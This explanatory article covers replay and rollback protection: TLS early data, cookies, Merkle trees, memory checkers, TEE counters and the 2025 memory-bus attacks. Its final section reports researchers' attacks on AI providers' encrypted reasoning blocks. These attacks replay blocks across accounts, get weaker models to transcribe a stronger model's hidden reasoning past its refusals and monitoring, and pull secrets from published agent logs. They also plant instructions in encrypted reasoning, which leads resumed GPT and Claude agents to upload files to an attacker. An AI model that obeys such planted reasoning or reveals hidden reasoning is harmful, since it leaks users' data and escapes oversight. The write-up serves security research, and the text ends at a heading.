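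The IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* describes the harm replayed messages can do. A shop may process a purchase twice. If a customer deletes a file and then creates another with the same name, a replay of the deletion can remove the new file. Even a request that changes nothing may be useful to an attacker who can repeat it many times and measure how long the server takes.

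The standard describes two ways for servers to accept early data only once. They can make each ticket valid for one use and delete it from a database when it comes back. Or they can record a unique value from each opening message, such as the browser's random value, and reject any message that repeats one.

To keep this second list short, the server also estimates when the message should have arrived. It takes the time of issue, which it stored in the ticket, and adds the estimated network delay and the ticket age that the browser reports. Suppose the server issued a ticket at 12:00:00, the delay is a tenth of a second, and the browser reports an age of one hour. The message should arrive at 13:00:00.1. If a copy arrives at 13:05, the reported age is still one hour, because a MAC covers it, so the server calculates that the copy is nearly five minutes late. This check works even if the browser's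 clock shows the wrong date, provided the clock runs at the right speed.

For clients on the Internet, the standard suggests a tolerance of about ten seconds. A server that receives 1,000 opening messages a second, each with a 32-byte random value, needs only about 320 kB to list the values from the last ten seconds. It needs the list as well as the time check, because an attacker on a fast network might fit billions of replays into the window. A server that has just restarted should refuse early data until its recording window no longer reaches back before the restart.

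Companies with many data centres struggle to keep one consistent list across all of them. In the standard's preferred arrangement, one storage zone decides whether to accept early data sent with a given ticket, and every other zone refuses it. A weaker arrangement keeps a separate list in each zone, so each zone can accept the same early data once. As a minimum, no single server may accept the same early data twice. Browsers can't detect which arrangement a site uses, so they must send only early data that is safe to repeat.

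These checks work in practice largely because a server that refuses a message can continue with the slower handshake, which delays the customer only briefly. An AI service that refuses returned state may have no such fallback if the client holds the only copy.

Retries create duplicates that none of these checks catch. An attacker can let early data reach one data centre and also send the opening message to another, which refuses the early data. The browser then sends its request again over an ordinary connection. TLS accepts the second request as new because the browser did send it twice, but the shop receives the same order twice. The standard leaves it to the application to recognise the duplicate, for instance by an order number that stays the same when the browser retries.

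### Why an encrypted token's nonce doesn't make it fresh

An encrypted cookie typically carries a random nonce, which the server reads from the cookie itself when decrypting it. A second copy carries the same nonce and decrypts as well as the first, so the nonce does not limit the cookie to a single use.

A *freshness nonce* protects the receiver from replayed messages, but only if the receiver checks it against a list of used values or a challenge that is still open. An *encryption nonce* only keeps the cipher secure, and the receiver doesn't need to store it.

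TLS uses a record count both to derive encryption nonces and to detect replayed records. On an open connection, each side counts the encrypted records and derives each record's nonce from that count. The sender doesn't transmit the count, so the receiver uses its own. If an attacker delivers record 8 a second time, the receiver tries to decrypt it with the nonce for record 9, and the authentication check fails.

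The shop could instead put the encryption nonces of its cookies on its list of used identifiers. This would stop customer 7 from using the same cookie twice, but may not stop them from spending the same credit twice. Suppose the shop encrypts a new cookie for every page it sends, and checks the list only at checkout so that customers can browse in several tabs. Customer 7 opens ten pages and collects ten cookies, each containing "customer 7, credit $100" but encrypted with a different nonce. The shop accepts each cookie once, for a total of $800 of goods. To prevent this, the shop needs to list an identifier for the credit itself, which all ten cookies would share.

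### When the author is the service's own past

Challenge and response can't help a service tell whether the state a client returns to it is current. The service created that state earlier, and it can't challenge its past self. The client can't answer a challenge either, because it has no key. The service could compute a new tag over the returned state and a new random number, but this would only show that the service had just tagged whatever the client handed it.

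Needham and Schroeder's register and time limit suit mail, where the sender is also absent, because each item should arrive once and fairly soon. Stored state often has neither property. An agent may resume from a checkpoint after waiting three weeks for approval, and it may read the same memory record a hundred times. A ten-minute expiry would reject a year-old note that nobody has changed since and is still current, but accept a minute-old note that the agent has already corrected.

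Version numbers are more promising, but the server must compare each cookie's number with the highest it has issued, not the highest it has accepted. Suppose the highest number it has accepted from customer 7 is 3. The shop issues cookie 4 with a credit of $100, then cancels the credit and issues cookie 5 with a balance of zero. The customer withholds cookie 5 and sends cookie 4. If the server checks only against the highest number accepted, it accepts cookie 4, because 4 is higher than 3. If it checks against the highest number issued, which is 5, it refuses cookie 4.

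The latest-version guarantee therefore requires a trusted record that changes whenever the service issues a new version. An 8-byte version number for each of a million customers takes 8 MB. The shop gains very little by storing version numbers instead of balances, since each balance would also fit in 8 bytes. For a million one-megabyte checkpoints, the version numbers take 1/125,000 of the space the checkpoints would.

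The relay must not be able to roll back the record of version numbers. If that record is in the same database as the checkpoints, and an administrator restores last week's backup, the old numbers match the old checkpoints and every check passes. A defence against that needs a small piece of memory that no backup can reset, such as a monotonic counter, which can only go up. It also needs a method, such as a Merkle tree of hashes, for verifying a large store against that memory.

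## How can a small trusted memory protect a large store from rollback?

Suppose the shop keeps the balances of eight customers in a database it doesn't trust, with one record per customer. A separate tag on each record wouldn't reveal a rollback, because last week's record for customer 7 has a valid tag too. The shop could compute one hash over the whole database and keep it somewhere safe, but it would have to read all eight records to check any one of them. A *Merkle tree*, which Ralph Merkle described in 1979, lets the shop check one record against a single trusted hash without reading the others.

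The shop builds the tree from the bottom up, where H is the hash function and R1 to R8 are the records:

1. It hashes each record: h1 = H(R1), and so on up to h8 = H(R8).
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), then h34, h56 and h78.
3. It hashes the results in pairs: h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
4. It hashes the last pair to get the *root*, H(h1234, h5678).

The root depends on every record, but with a common hash function it is only 32 bytes long. The shop keeps the root in trusted memory and leaves the records and the other 14 hashes in the database.

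To read R7, the shop asks the database for R7, h8, h56 and h1234. It hashes R7 and combines the result with h8 to get h78, combines that with h56 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234 to get a root. If this root matches the trusted root, R7 is the current record.

When customer 7 spends $80, the shop makes the same check, then repeats the calculation with the new record, "customer 7, credit $20", and the same three neighbouring hashes. The result replaces the old root in trusted memory. If the shop skipped the check, it could build a false h56 from a dishonest database into the new root.

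Suppose the database returns the old record, "customer 7, credit $100". With the same neighbouring hashes, it leads to the old root, which no longer matches the one in trusted memory. To pass the check, the database would have to supply other hashes that combine with the old record to give the new root. That would require two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can find in practice if the hash function is secure. Restoring the entire database from last week's backup fails too, because every record in it leads to last week's root.

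The tree also fixes each record's position. The database can't return R5 in place of R7 undetected, because the shop combines the hashes in a different order for each position. It can't leave out a record undetected either. But the check won't catch a false balance that the shop itself wrote.

A proof grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles. It takes 20 hashes (640 bytes) for 1,048,576 records and 30 hashes (960 bytes) for about a billion. The trusted memory stays at 32 bytes, compared with 8 MB for a million version numbers. But every write changes the root, so two servers can't update different records without coordinating.

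### The least that checking can cost

Blum, Evans and colleagues studied this problem in general terms in 1991 and defined a *memory checker*, a program that sits between a user and a large unreliable memory. For each request, the checker reads or writes some places in the unreliable memory, consults its small reliable memory, and either gives the correct answer or reports a fault. Its overhead is p bits of reliable memory and q accesses to the unreliable memory per request.

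In *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa summarise the results of Blum's group for a memory of size n, where p is the size of the trusted memory and q is the number of accesses per request. With cryptography, p can be about the length of a key, and q grows in proportion to log n, as it does in a Merkle tree. Without cryptographic assumptions, q is about n/p, so a checker with 1,000 trusted bits would need on the order of 1,000 accesses per request for a million-bit memory. Naor and Rothblum later proved that any substantial improvement on n/p requires cryptography. Blum's group also proved that the trusted memory must hold at least about log n bits.

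These results are for *online* checkers, which must catch a wrong answer before the user relies on it. An *offline* checker reports errors only after a batch of requests, so a shop using one might learn that a customer had spent the same credit twice only after the goods had left. The checker can keep one running summary of everything it has written and another of everything it has read, then compare the two at the end of the batch. This takes only a constant number of accesses per request on average, however large the memory, and requires no cryptographic assumptions. *Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage*, by Clarke, Gassend and colleagues, extended the method to active attackers and presented a hybrid of online and offline checkers for file systems and databases.

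For online checkers, the logarithmic overhead is nearly unavoidable. *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2009) proved this for checkers that always access the same places for a given request. As Boyle and colleagues describe it, the proof starts with a rollback. Suppose a checker makes only one access per request, to a place reserved for that record, and Alice wants to send Bob a random string of n bits.

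1. Both begin with the same store, in which all n records are 0, and the same checker.
2. Alice uses the checker to write a 1 in every record whose bit in her string is 1.
3. She sends Bob only the checker's reliable memory.
4. Bob combines it with the original store, which is now out of date, and reads every record.

Where Alice wrote nothing, the checker returns 0 because that part of the store is still current. Where she wrote a 1, a correct checker can't accept the old 0, so it reports a fault. Bob can therefore work out the whole string. Since nobody can pack n random bits into fewer than n bits, the reliable memory must be at least as large as the store.

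Boyle and colleagues proved the limit for all online checkers, including those that choose their accesses at random or depending on what they have just read. Their theorem states that

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q).

Unless the reliable memory is almost as large as the store, q must be at least on the order of log n / log log n. For a million records, log n is about 20 and log n / log log n is about 4.6. The theorem does not specify constant factors, so these figures show only that the possible savings over a Merkle tree are modest. Papamanthou and Tamassia's 2011 construction reaches this limit.

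A designer can reduce the number of accesses per read by increasing the number per write, or the reverse. In a construction by Dwork and colleagues, one kind of request takes about log_d n accesses for n records and the other takes about d times as many, for any d the designer chooses. For a million records and d = 1,024, that is roughly 2 and 2,000 accesses. Boyle and colleagues showed that if reads take a constant number of accesses and the reliable memory is small, the number of accesses per write must grow as a power of n. It is still unknown whether, for checkers in general, reads must take many accesses when writes take very few.

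### Keeping the root through a restart

Much of the research on keeping a root safe concerns *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), parts of a processor that isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In SGX, Intel's best-known version, the isolated program is an *enclave*. An enclave loses its memory when the power goes off, so it encrypts and tags its state and has the operating system store it. After a restart, it must rely on whatever the operating system gives back.

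*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who empties a bank account managed by an enclave, restarts the enclave with its original state and spends the money again, as customer 7 did with cookie A. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives the example of Signal, a messaging service that lets users recover secret keys with a short PIN and limits the number of wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud provider could use up the permitted guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and keep guessing.

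A monotonic counter can expose such a rollback. The enclave advances the counter at each update and includes the new value and any Merkle root in the state it saves. After a restart, it accepts only a state whose value matches the counter.

Hardware counters are slow and wear out. Matetic and colleagues found that advancing an SGX counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and that the memory storing it failed after about 1.05 million writes. At one update every 250 milliseconds, the memory would last about three days. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all the counters.

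Crashes cause a further difficulty because the enclave must both advance the counter and save the new state, and the power can fail in between. Say the disk holds state 5 and the counter is at 5. If the enclave advances the counter first, a crash leaves the counter at 6 with only state 5 on disk, so the enclave rejects that state and can never run again. If it saves first, a crash leaves state 6 on disk and the counter at 5. The enclave could recover by accepting a state one step ahead of the counter, but then an attacker who cuts the power at the right moment could give it either state 5 or state 6.

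Letting the enclave repeat its last request after a crash doesn't solve this by itself. An attacker could guess a PIN, cut the power, and then submit a different guess as the request to be repeated. Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, prevent this by replacing the counter with a summary of every request so far:

summary_n = H(summary_(n−1), request_n)

The summary sits in a small protected memory on a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Ordinary software saves the current state and the next request to disk before it calls the protected program. The program checks that the state is current, updates the summary, carries out the request and returns a new state. If a crash destroys the new state, the software supplies the old state and the saved request again. The program hashes the two together as in the formula and compares the result with the summary. They match only if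 the request is the same, so an attacker can't substitute a different PIN guess. Because the program is deterministic, repeating the request produces the same result as before, and the attacker learns nothing new.

The program must update the summary before it carries out the request. If a wrong password takes longer to reject than a correct one takes to accept, an attacker could cut the power as soon as acceptance is overdue. If the program had not yet updated the summary, the wrong guess would leave no trace.

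Parno and colleagues measured how long each protection took. Launching the isolated program took about 50 milliseconds, encryption and a MAC added 7 milliseconds, and rollback protection added another 76, of which 43 were spent writing the request to disk and 33 updating the chip. The chip's permanent memory lasted for only about 100,000 writes, so a program writing once a second would wear it out in under 28 hours. A faster version keeps the running summary in a register on the chip and writes it to the permanent memory only twice per boot, but it needs a backup power supply.

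Strackx and Piessens's *Ariadne* reduces the wear to the theoretical minimum by changing a single bit of permanent memory for each update. An ordinary binary counter changes four bits when it goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000). A Gray code avoids this by ordering the binary patterns so that neighbours differ in only one bit. If a program crashes after accepting an input, it can continue only with that input, as in Memoir.

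### Storing the latest version on other machines

ROTE stores the counter in enclaves on several other machines. When an enclave updates its state, it sends the new counter value to those enclaves, and after a restart it retrieves the latest value from them. Updates took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network.

If at most u machines are unreachable and at most f are under an attacker's control, the group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines. The enclave can count on only n − u replies, so it waits for that many both when it stores a value and when it asks for one. Any two sets of n − u machines share at least n − 2u members. That overlap must contain more than f machines so that at least one honest machine in it has seen the latest value. With one compromised machine and one unreachable, the group needs four machines, and the enclave waits for three replies. An attacker who resets the entire group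 at once can still return it to its initial state.

Nimble offers similar protection as a cloud service. Its trusted part is a set of small programs called *endorsers*, which run in TEEs and keep only the latest entry of each customer's log in memory. Endorsers have no command for returning to an earlier entry. To read the latest state, an application sends a random nonce, and a majority of the endorsers sign the nonce together with the latest entry. Challenge and response works here because the endorsers have been running since the last update and still have it in memory.

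The application can keep its data in ordinary storage and put only a hash in the log. It saves the data first, with the next number and a signature, and then adds the hash to the log. If the stored data is one step ahead of the log after a restart, the application adds the missing entry. It must withhold the result of a request until the log entry is complete. Otherwise, an attacker could see the result of a PIN guess and then discard the update. Parno and colleagues had rejected a related two-step design because an attacker might learn the result from the size of the new state or the time taken. Angel and colleagues exclude such leaks from their threat model.

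| Method | Where the latest version is recorded | Measured time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | Flash memory on the motherboard | 80–250 ms per increment | About 1.05 million writes |
| Memoir | Security chip | 76 ms added per request | About 100,000 writes in the basic version |
| ROTE | Enclaves on other machines | 1–2 ms per update on a local network | An attacker can reset the whole group at once |
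| Nimble | A majority of endorsers | Under 3.2 ms with storage in memory; about 30 ms per write with Azure Table | Losing a majority of endorsers |

The measurements come from different machines and years, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Moving the record to other machines saves time and avoids wear, but those machines also crash. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman point out in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that a TEE protects a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, an attacker can roll back whatever the program saved to disk. Nimble's endorsers never reload their state from a disk. When the provider replaces them, a majority of the old endorsers sign their final state and erase their signing keys before the new ones take over. If a majority crash before doing this, Nimble must either stop or give up its guarantee.

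All these systems would also reject a backup that an administrator restores for a good reason, so deliberate recovery needs its own authorised procedure.

### Forks

A counter checked only at startup doesn't prevent a *fork*, in which the same earlier state has two continuations, each valid by itself. Matetic and colleagues describe an operating system that starts two copies of an enclave from the current state. The counter matches for both copies. The operating system then sends all updates to one copy and all queries to the other, which keeps giving outdated answers.

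Nimble lets only one of the two copies add each new entry to the log. Every new entry must carry the next number in the sequence. If the log ends at entry 5 and both copies try to add entry 6, the endorsers accept whichever arrives first and refuse the other. A copy that only reads must request the latest entry from the endorsers each time, or it may answer from an old one.

Without a trusted party to keep the root or the counter, users can't always detect a rollback at once. Suppose Alice and Bob share a price list on a server that neither trusts. Bob connects while Alice is offline and sees no new changes. He can't tell whether Alice made none or the server is hiding them, because he receives the same data in both cases.

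*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) presents a file system that makes such deception hard to keep up. In a simple version, every user digitally signs the entire history of changes up to and including their own. Before making a change, a user checks the signatures in the history and checks that their own last change is still there.

Say the price list has had ten changes. Alice makes the eleventh, and the server hides it from Bob. Bob then makes his own change and signs a history with the first ten changes and his, but not Alice's. If the server ever shows Alice this history, she will see that her change is missing. Once the server hides one user's change from another, it can never show either of them the other's new changes without being exposed. This property is called *fork consistency*.

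Alice and Bob can discover the fork by comparing the hashes of their latest histories over the phone. SUNDR performed about as well as NFS, a widely used network file system without these protections. But SUNDR only detects a fork, possibly long after someone has acted on an old price, and users need a communication channel the server doesn't control. A user who can't compare histories with anyone can detect only a rollback to a point before the last change they remember.

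Clients of an enclave can use the same approach. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) have the clients detect rollbacks and forks together, so the enclave doesn't need a trusted counter.

### When the untrusted store is the computer's own memory

A processor has the same problem with its memory chips. A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor, but someone with access to the motherboard can place a device between the processor and the memory and replay old data. The first SGX processors could detect this because they kept a tree of counters and tags over the protected memory, with its root inside the processor.

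That tree covered only about 128 MB in the first processors, and checking it slowed memory access more as the protected area grew. Cloud customers wanted to protect entire virtual machines, which have far more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the move from enclaves on PCs to virtual machines on servers brought major changes in hardware design. According to Angel and colleagues, the latest version of SGX, its successor TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, gave up memory integrity against physical attackers for performance.

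Without the tree, encrypting the same data differently on each write also became harder. This requires a value that changes with every write, and the processor needs that value again to decrypt. Storing these values in ordinary memory would let an attacker roll them back with the data. Intel and AMD instead use AES-XTS, an encryption mode that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address.

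In 2025, researchers published three attacks on these designs. *Battering RAM*, by teams at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, depends directly on replay. It uses a device that, according to Keysight (2025), cost less than $50 and grounded two of the memory's address lines while the machine was running, so that two addresses reached the same memory cell. The attackers could then restore old encrypted data or move it between regions, and the processor would decrypt it as usual. They could read and change the memory of SGX enclaves, and on AMD's SEV-SNP they could falsify *attestation*, the processor's signed statement telling remote users which program it is running in a TEE. Intel and AMD had responded to the KU Leuven team's earlier BadRAM attack with firmware that looks for such duplicate addresses. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) explains that the new device evades these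 checks by creating the duplicates at runtime.

*WireTap*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, records data without altering it, using equipment that cost about $1,000. As Intel describes it, the researchers recorded encrypted data that could take only a few possible values and compiled a dictionary that matched each ciphertext with its contents. Keysight attributes both WireTap and Battering RAM to encryption without integrity or freshness, though this is true only indirectly for WireTap. A tree that only checked what the processor reads would not have prevented the recording, but encryption that changed with every write would have made the dictionary useless.

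In October 2025, *TEE.fail* extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the newer type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. They could also use these keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protections and run AI workloads without any TEE. A press report, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, adds that a TEE.fail attacker can replay copied ciphertext. But Intel describes the device as passive, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports only a loss of confidentiality. The attack therefore seems to depend on repeating ciphertext, not on returning old data to the processor. AMD plans no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP.

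Stolen attestation keys could also undermine systems that rely on TEEs to prevent rollback. A Nimble customer uses attestation to check that the endorsers are genuine. A provider with a stolen key could falsely attest that ordinary programs are endorsers, and these programs could sign any earlier entry as the latest. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, arguing that anyone who runs a TEE in a provider's data centre has already accepted that risk.

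## What happened when AI providers sent encrypted reasoning to their customers?

Customers store the reasoning blocks, and no trusted counter or root hash shows which block is current. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rejected altered blocks but accepted most intact ones wherever a customer put them. In May and July, independent researchers tested what a customer could do by choosing where to put intact blocks.

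### How a reasoning block travels

A Claude model that reasons before it answers returns a *thinking block* ahead of its reply. According to Anthropic's documentation, the block has two main fields. The `thinking` field contains a summary written by a different model or, by default on newer models, nothing. The `signature` field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. When the client returns the block, the server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the model's prompt. The server ignores any text a customer adds to an empty `thinking` field. When Anthropic redacts part of the reasoning for safety, the client instead gets a `redacted_thinking` block, which has one encrypted field, `data`, and no readable text.

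The client must return the model's thinking blocks until the model has finished its answer. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent where a parcel is. The model reasons, requests a parcel lookup from the client's program, and stops. The program sends the result in a new request, which must also include the thinking block because the answer is unfinished. The client must return all of that answer's blocks so far, unedited and in their original order. Once the answer is complete, the client may leave old blocks out, as long as it doesn't remove one from between two that it keeps. Anthropic recommends sending everything, though some older models discard reasoning from earlier turns even if the client sends it.

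OpenAI customers who let the company store the conversation can refer to the previous response by its identifier. Customers who have turned storage off can instead request a field called `encrypted_content` with each piece of reasoning and send it back with later requests, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* as it stood in June 2026. When the model calls tools, OpenAI strongly recommends returning all the reasoning since the user's last message, and its servers ignore whatever isn't relevant.

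Google's thought signatures serve the same purpose for Gemini. Panfilov and colleagues describe a design shared by the three companies, which consists of the encrypted reasoning, a nonce, a tag, and a header that can identify the model, block type, version and key.

### Old blocks in new conversations

Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, came across these blocks in May 2026, when an agent he was setting up returned an error about a signature in a thinking block. He wondered why anyone would protect a model's reasoning against tampering and spent a weekend testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's blocks.

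The servers rejected altered blocks, including ones that combined fields from two different blocks. An unaltered old block still worked when sent out of order in the same session, in a different session, or in another account's session. OpenAI's blocks also worked across models, while Claude models were less likely to accept each other's blocks.

Accepting an old block within the same session is a failure of freshness. A client could send back reasoning that the model had since abandoned, and the server couldn't detect this. A single-use rule, like the one that protects payments, wouldn't work here because an honest client returns the same block with every later request in the conversation. Accepting the block in another session or account is a failure of context binding.

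Green concluded that each provider was probably using one key for all its customers. If each account had its own key, a block from one account would fail verification in another. The evidence also fits a handful of keys, since a header naming the key would let the server pick the right one for any block. Either way, customers who had forbidden the provider to keep their data shared a key with other customers, and anyone who obtained that key could read the reasoning in all their saved transcripts.

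A server may decrypt a block without the model using it, so Green looked for signs that the model had read the contents. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. Green put the encrypted block into a new session on a different account, and GPT-5.5 produced the same number without being asked for it. This happened only occasionally, and most replayed blocks had no visible effect. When instructions in the first session told the model to keep something secret, it usually kept the secret in the second session too. Green suspected that there was a way to extract such secrets but didn't find one.

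He did find a leak that requires no replay. He gave a model a secret byte and told it never to reveal it. He then asked it to do a short calculation in its hidden reasoning if a certain bit was 0, and a long one if the bit was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the length of the encrypted block and the time the model took to reply each showed which calculation it had done. The test used 80 trials, ten for each of the eight bits. Better keys or context binding can't repair this failure of confidentiality, because encryption doesn't hide a message's length.

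Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programs before publishing them on 29 May. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce his report. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but said it might revise its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Developers had reason to be careful, because a stranger chatting with a model through an application that doesn't filter input might slip a reasoning block of their own into the conversation.

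### Blocks that OpenAI refused

Green's success in moving OpenAI blocks between accounts conflicts with what other people had seen. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a fault that users ran into in February with LiteLLM, a program that spreads requests over several accounts. A customer's first request always worked, but if the next one went to an account in a different organization, OpenAI's interface rejected the reasoning block because its organization identifier did not match. This happened more often the more accounts a customer used. If requests were spread randomly over four organizations, three out of four follow-up requests would fail. LiteLLM now labels each block with the account it came from, sends later requests containing the block to that account, and removes the label before passing the block to OpenAI.

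The same error appears in *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. A user reached a usage limit mid-session, switched from a ChatGPT login to a personal API key, and could no longer continue the conversation. Another participant replied that the only way to continue it was to delete the reasoning from the locally stored history.

Encrypted reasoning causes more trouble for resellers that pool many ChatGPT subscriptions behind one address than for ordinary customers. Schmalbach reports in *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem* that one operator told customers to start a new conversation whenever they changed channels. The developers of codex2api, a program for building such pools, wrote on 9 July that OpenAI's encrypted reasoning was tied to the account. Since 5 June, OpenAI has also encrypted the messages that a parent agent sends to its sub-agents, so a reseller has to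 keep a whole team of agents on one subscription, even if that subscription is full and others are idle.

The wording of the error suggests that OpenAI's server read an organization identifier from the block and compared it with the account making the request. Trying the wrong key would have shown only that verification had failed, but this error specified that the organization was wrong. Kankute and colleagues took the error to mean that OpenAI encrypts each organization's blocks under a separate key, but the server could do this simpler check with one key for everybody.

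Such a check would have stopped Green's test between accounts if OpenAI had applied it to every request. OpenAI evidently didn't, because in July Panfilov and colleagues could still use OpenAI blocks they had found in strangers' published sessions. Perhaps the check covered only certain products or kinds of account. That might also be why OpenAI couldn't reproduce Green's result.

### Session, user and model

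Panfilov and colleagues built on Green's work and distinguished three levels of portability. A block is portable between sessions if a user can return it out of order or in a later conversation. It is portable between users if another user can return it, and portable between models if a model can read reasoning that a different model produced. Portability between models is useful to honest customers, who can switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task without losing the reasoning so far.

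The researchers tested combinations of models in July 2026. They counted a block as portable only if the receiving model responded to its contents.

| Model that produced the block | Models that could read it in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 only |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | All five, and Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | All three |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | The model itself and the three GPT-5.6 models |
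| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite, Robotics 1.6 | All six |

Anthropic and OpenAI had set some limits on which models could read another model's reasoning. No other Claude model in the test could read Fable 5's reasoning, and OpenAI's older models couldn't read the reasoning of newer ones. But both companies still let a much weaker model read a strong model's reasoning. Opus 4.8's reasoning blocks worked in Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol's worked in Luna, the least capable model of its generation.

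### A weaker model that reads aloud

Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests to reveal their hidden reasoning, and some also filter the output. Their small, cheap models have weaker defences. Panfilov and colleagues found that they could induce a weaker model to transcribe an encrypted reasoning block from a stronger model of the same provider into its visible answer. The transcription did not involve the stronger model, so a provider that monitored only that model for suspicious requests would have missed it.

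To measure how complete the transcripts were, Panfilov and colleagues had each of 17 models solve 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. They compared the length of each transcript with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported for the original. They reported a median ratio of 1.00 for all three companies, and between 82% and 89% of the transcripts were within 5% of the original length. The transcripts were about five times as long as the summaries that the providers show to customers.

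Most of the transcripts are probably close to the originals, because a model that made up the text would have no obvious way to match the originals' lengths so closely across thousands of blocks. A transcript of the right length could still contain the wrong words, though, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't verify every token because they had no original text to compare with.

Competitors who train their own models on this material, a practice called *distillation*, gain more from a worked solution than from the final answer. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers guessed at GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning from its answers and summaries, then trained a small model on those guesses. The model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. Transcribing 10,000 blocks of real reasoning would have cost about $720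 at July's prices.

The hidden reasoning can also contain things that a model wouldn't tell a user. In one example, Opus 4.8 answered a question about car theft with harmless advice for manufacturers, while its transcribed reasoning went through the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Providers have a reason not to train models to omit such passages, since the models might learn to hide what they are thinking, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring them.

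Both harms are failures of confidentiality. The encryption hid the reasoning from the client, but a model has to read it to continue, so the reasoning could leak through any model that accepted the block and could be made to reveal its contents. Missing context binding made this much easier to exploit, because a customer could choose the model that leaked most easily. Freshness checks would not have helped, because the attack works on a new block as well as an old one, and an attacker who could use each block only once would use it on that model.

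### Secrets in published logs

Anyone could do the same with a stranger's blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 blocks from 6,708 agent sessions that developers had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They had every block transcribed and used another language model to flag private information in the transcripts.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
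| 1,028 | Blocks with at least one leak (0.3% of all blocks) |
| 328 | Sessions with at least one real sensitive item (4.9% of all sessions) |
| 912 | Distinct leaked items from all sources, including benchmark runs |
| 367 and 182 | Items of personal information and credentials, also from all sources |
| 704 | Distinct leaked items from real users' sessions only |
| 64 | Items among those 704 that appear nowhere in the visible conversation |

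The 912 items fall into three categories. If the groups of 367 and 182 are two of them, the third contains 363. The benchmark runs inflate the figures for personal information because some benchmarks give the agent an invented person's passport and payment card. The items from real users included 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

Secrets commonly ended up in the encrypted reasoning when users asked agents to clean up a session. When a user asks an agent to remove the passwords from a project before publishing it, the model goes through the history and lists those passwords in its hidden reasoning. The visible files are then clean, but the encrypted block contains the whole list. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex had repeated in its hidden reasoning the API keys it was supposed to delete.

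The 64 items that were missing from the visible conversation are the hardest to interpret. The researchers suggest that the model may have taken them from its memory of other sessions, or that users may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing it. The transcribing model may also have invented some of them, which nobody can rule out without the original reasoning.

A developer can delete a thinking block but can't redact it. Anthropic now tells customers who remove a secret from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the secret first appears.

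In these leaks, both confidentiality and context binding to the user failed. If a block had worked only in the account that created it, a stranger who copied it from GitHub could not have used it. Checking recency would have helped a little. If blocks had expired after a month, older logs would have been safe, but a stranger could still have read the newer ones.

### An instruction in somebody else's reasoning

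An attacker can also publish an agent run whose history contains a planted block. Long runs are expensive, so people sometimes continue one that somebody else has shared instead of starting their own. Panfilov and colleagues tested what happens when someone continues a run with a planted block.

Researchers had o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, reason about an instruction to send a copy of every PowerPoint file to an outside server. They put the resulting block of encrypted reasoning into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that would add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

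The second demonstration used a long run from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve other models through further training. The planted block contained an instruction for the agent to record its research methods in a text file and upload the file after each change. When the researchers resumed the run as a victim would, Claude Opus 4.7 uploaded the file after every update.

The attacker didn't have to forge a tag in either case, because anyone with an account can get a model to reason about a sentence of their choice, and the provider then encrypts and tags that reasoning.

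Someone who inspects the shared log before resuming it sees ordinary messages and a long string of random-looking characters. A program that scans the conversation for suspicious instructions has only the same text to check. Only the model receives the decrypted text, and it treats that text as its own earlier reasoning, which it has more reason to trust than a document or a web page. The effects are easier to detect than the cause. A careful reader could find the upload command in the script, and a network monitor could detect the research notes leaving the machine.

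Even a provider's summary might not have revealed the instruction. On one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, Opus 4.8's summary described a step-by-step derivation, but the transcribed reasoning began by recognising the problem and stating the answer.

Context binding failed here, both to the session and to the user. Confidentiality held as intended, but this hurt the victim, who couldn't read the instruction that the model was about to follow. Freshness mattered little, since the attacker could have made the block that same morning.

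### What the providers fixed, and when

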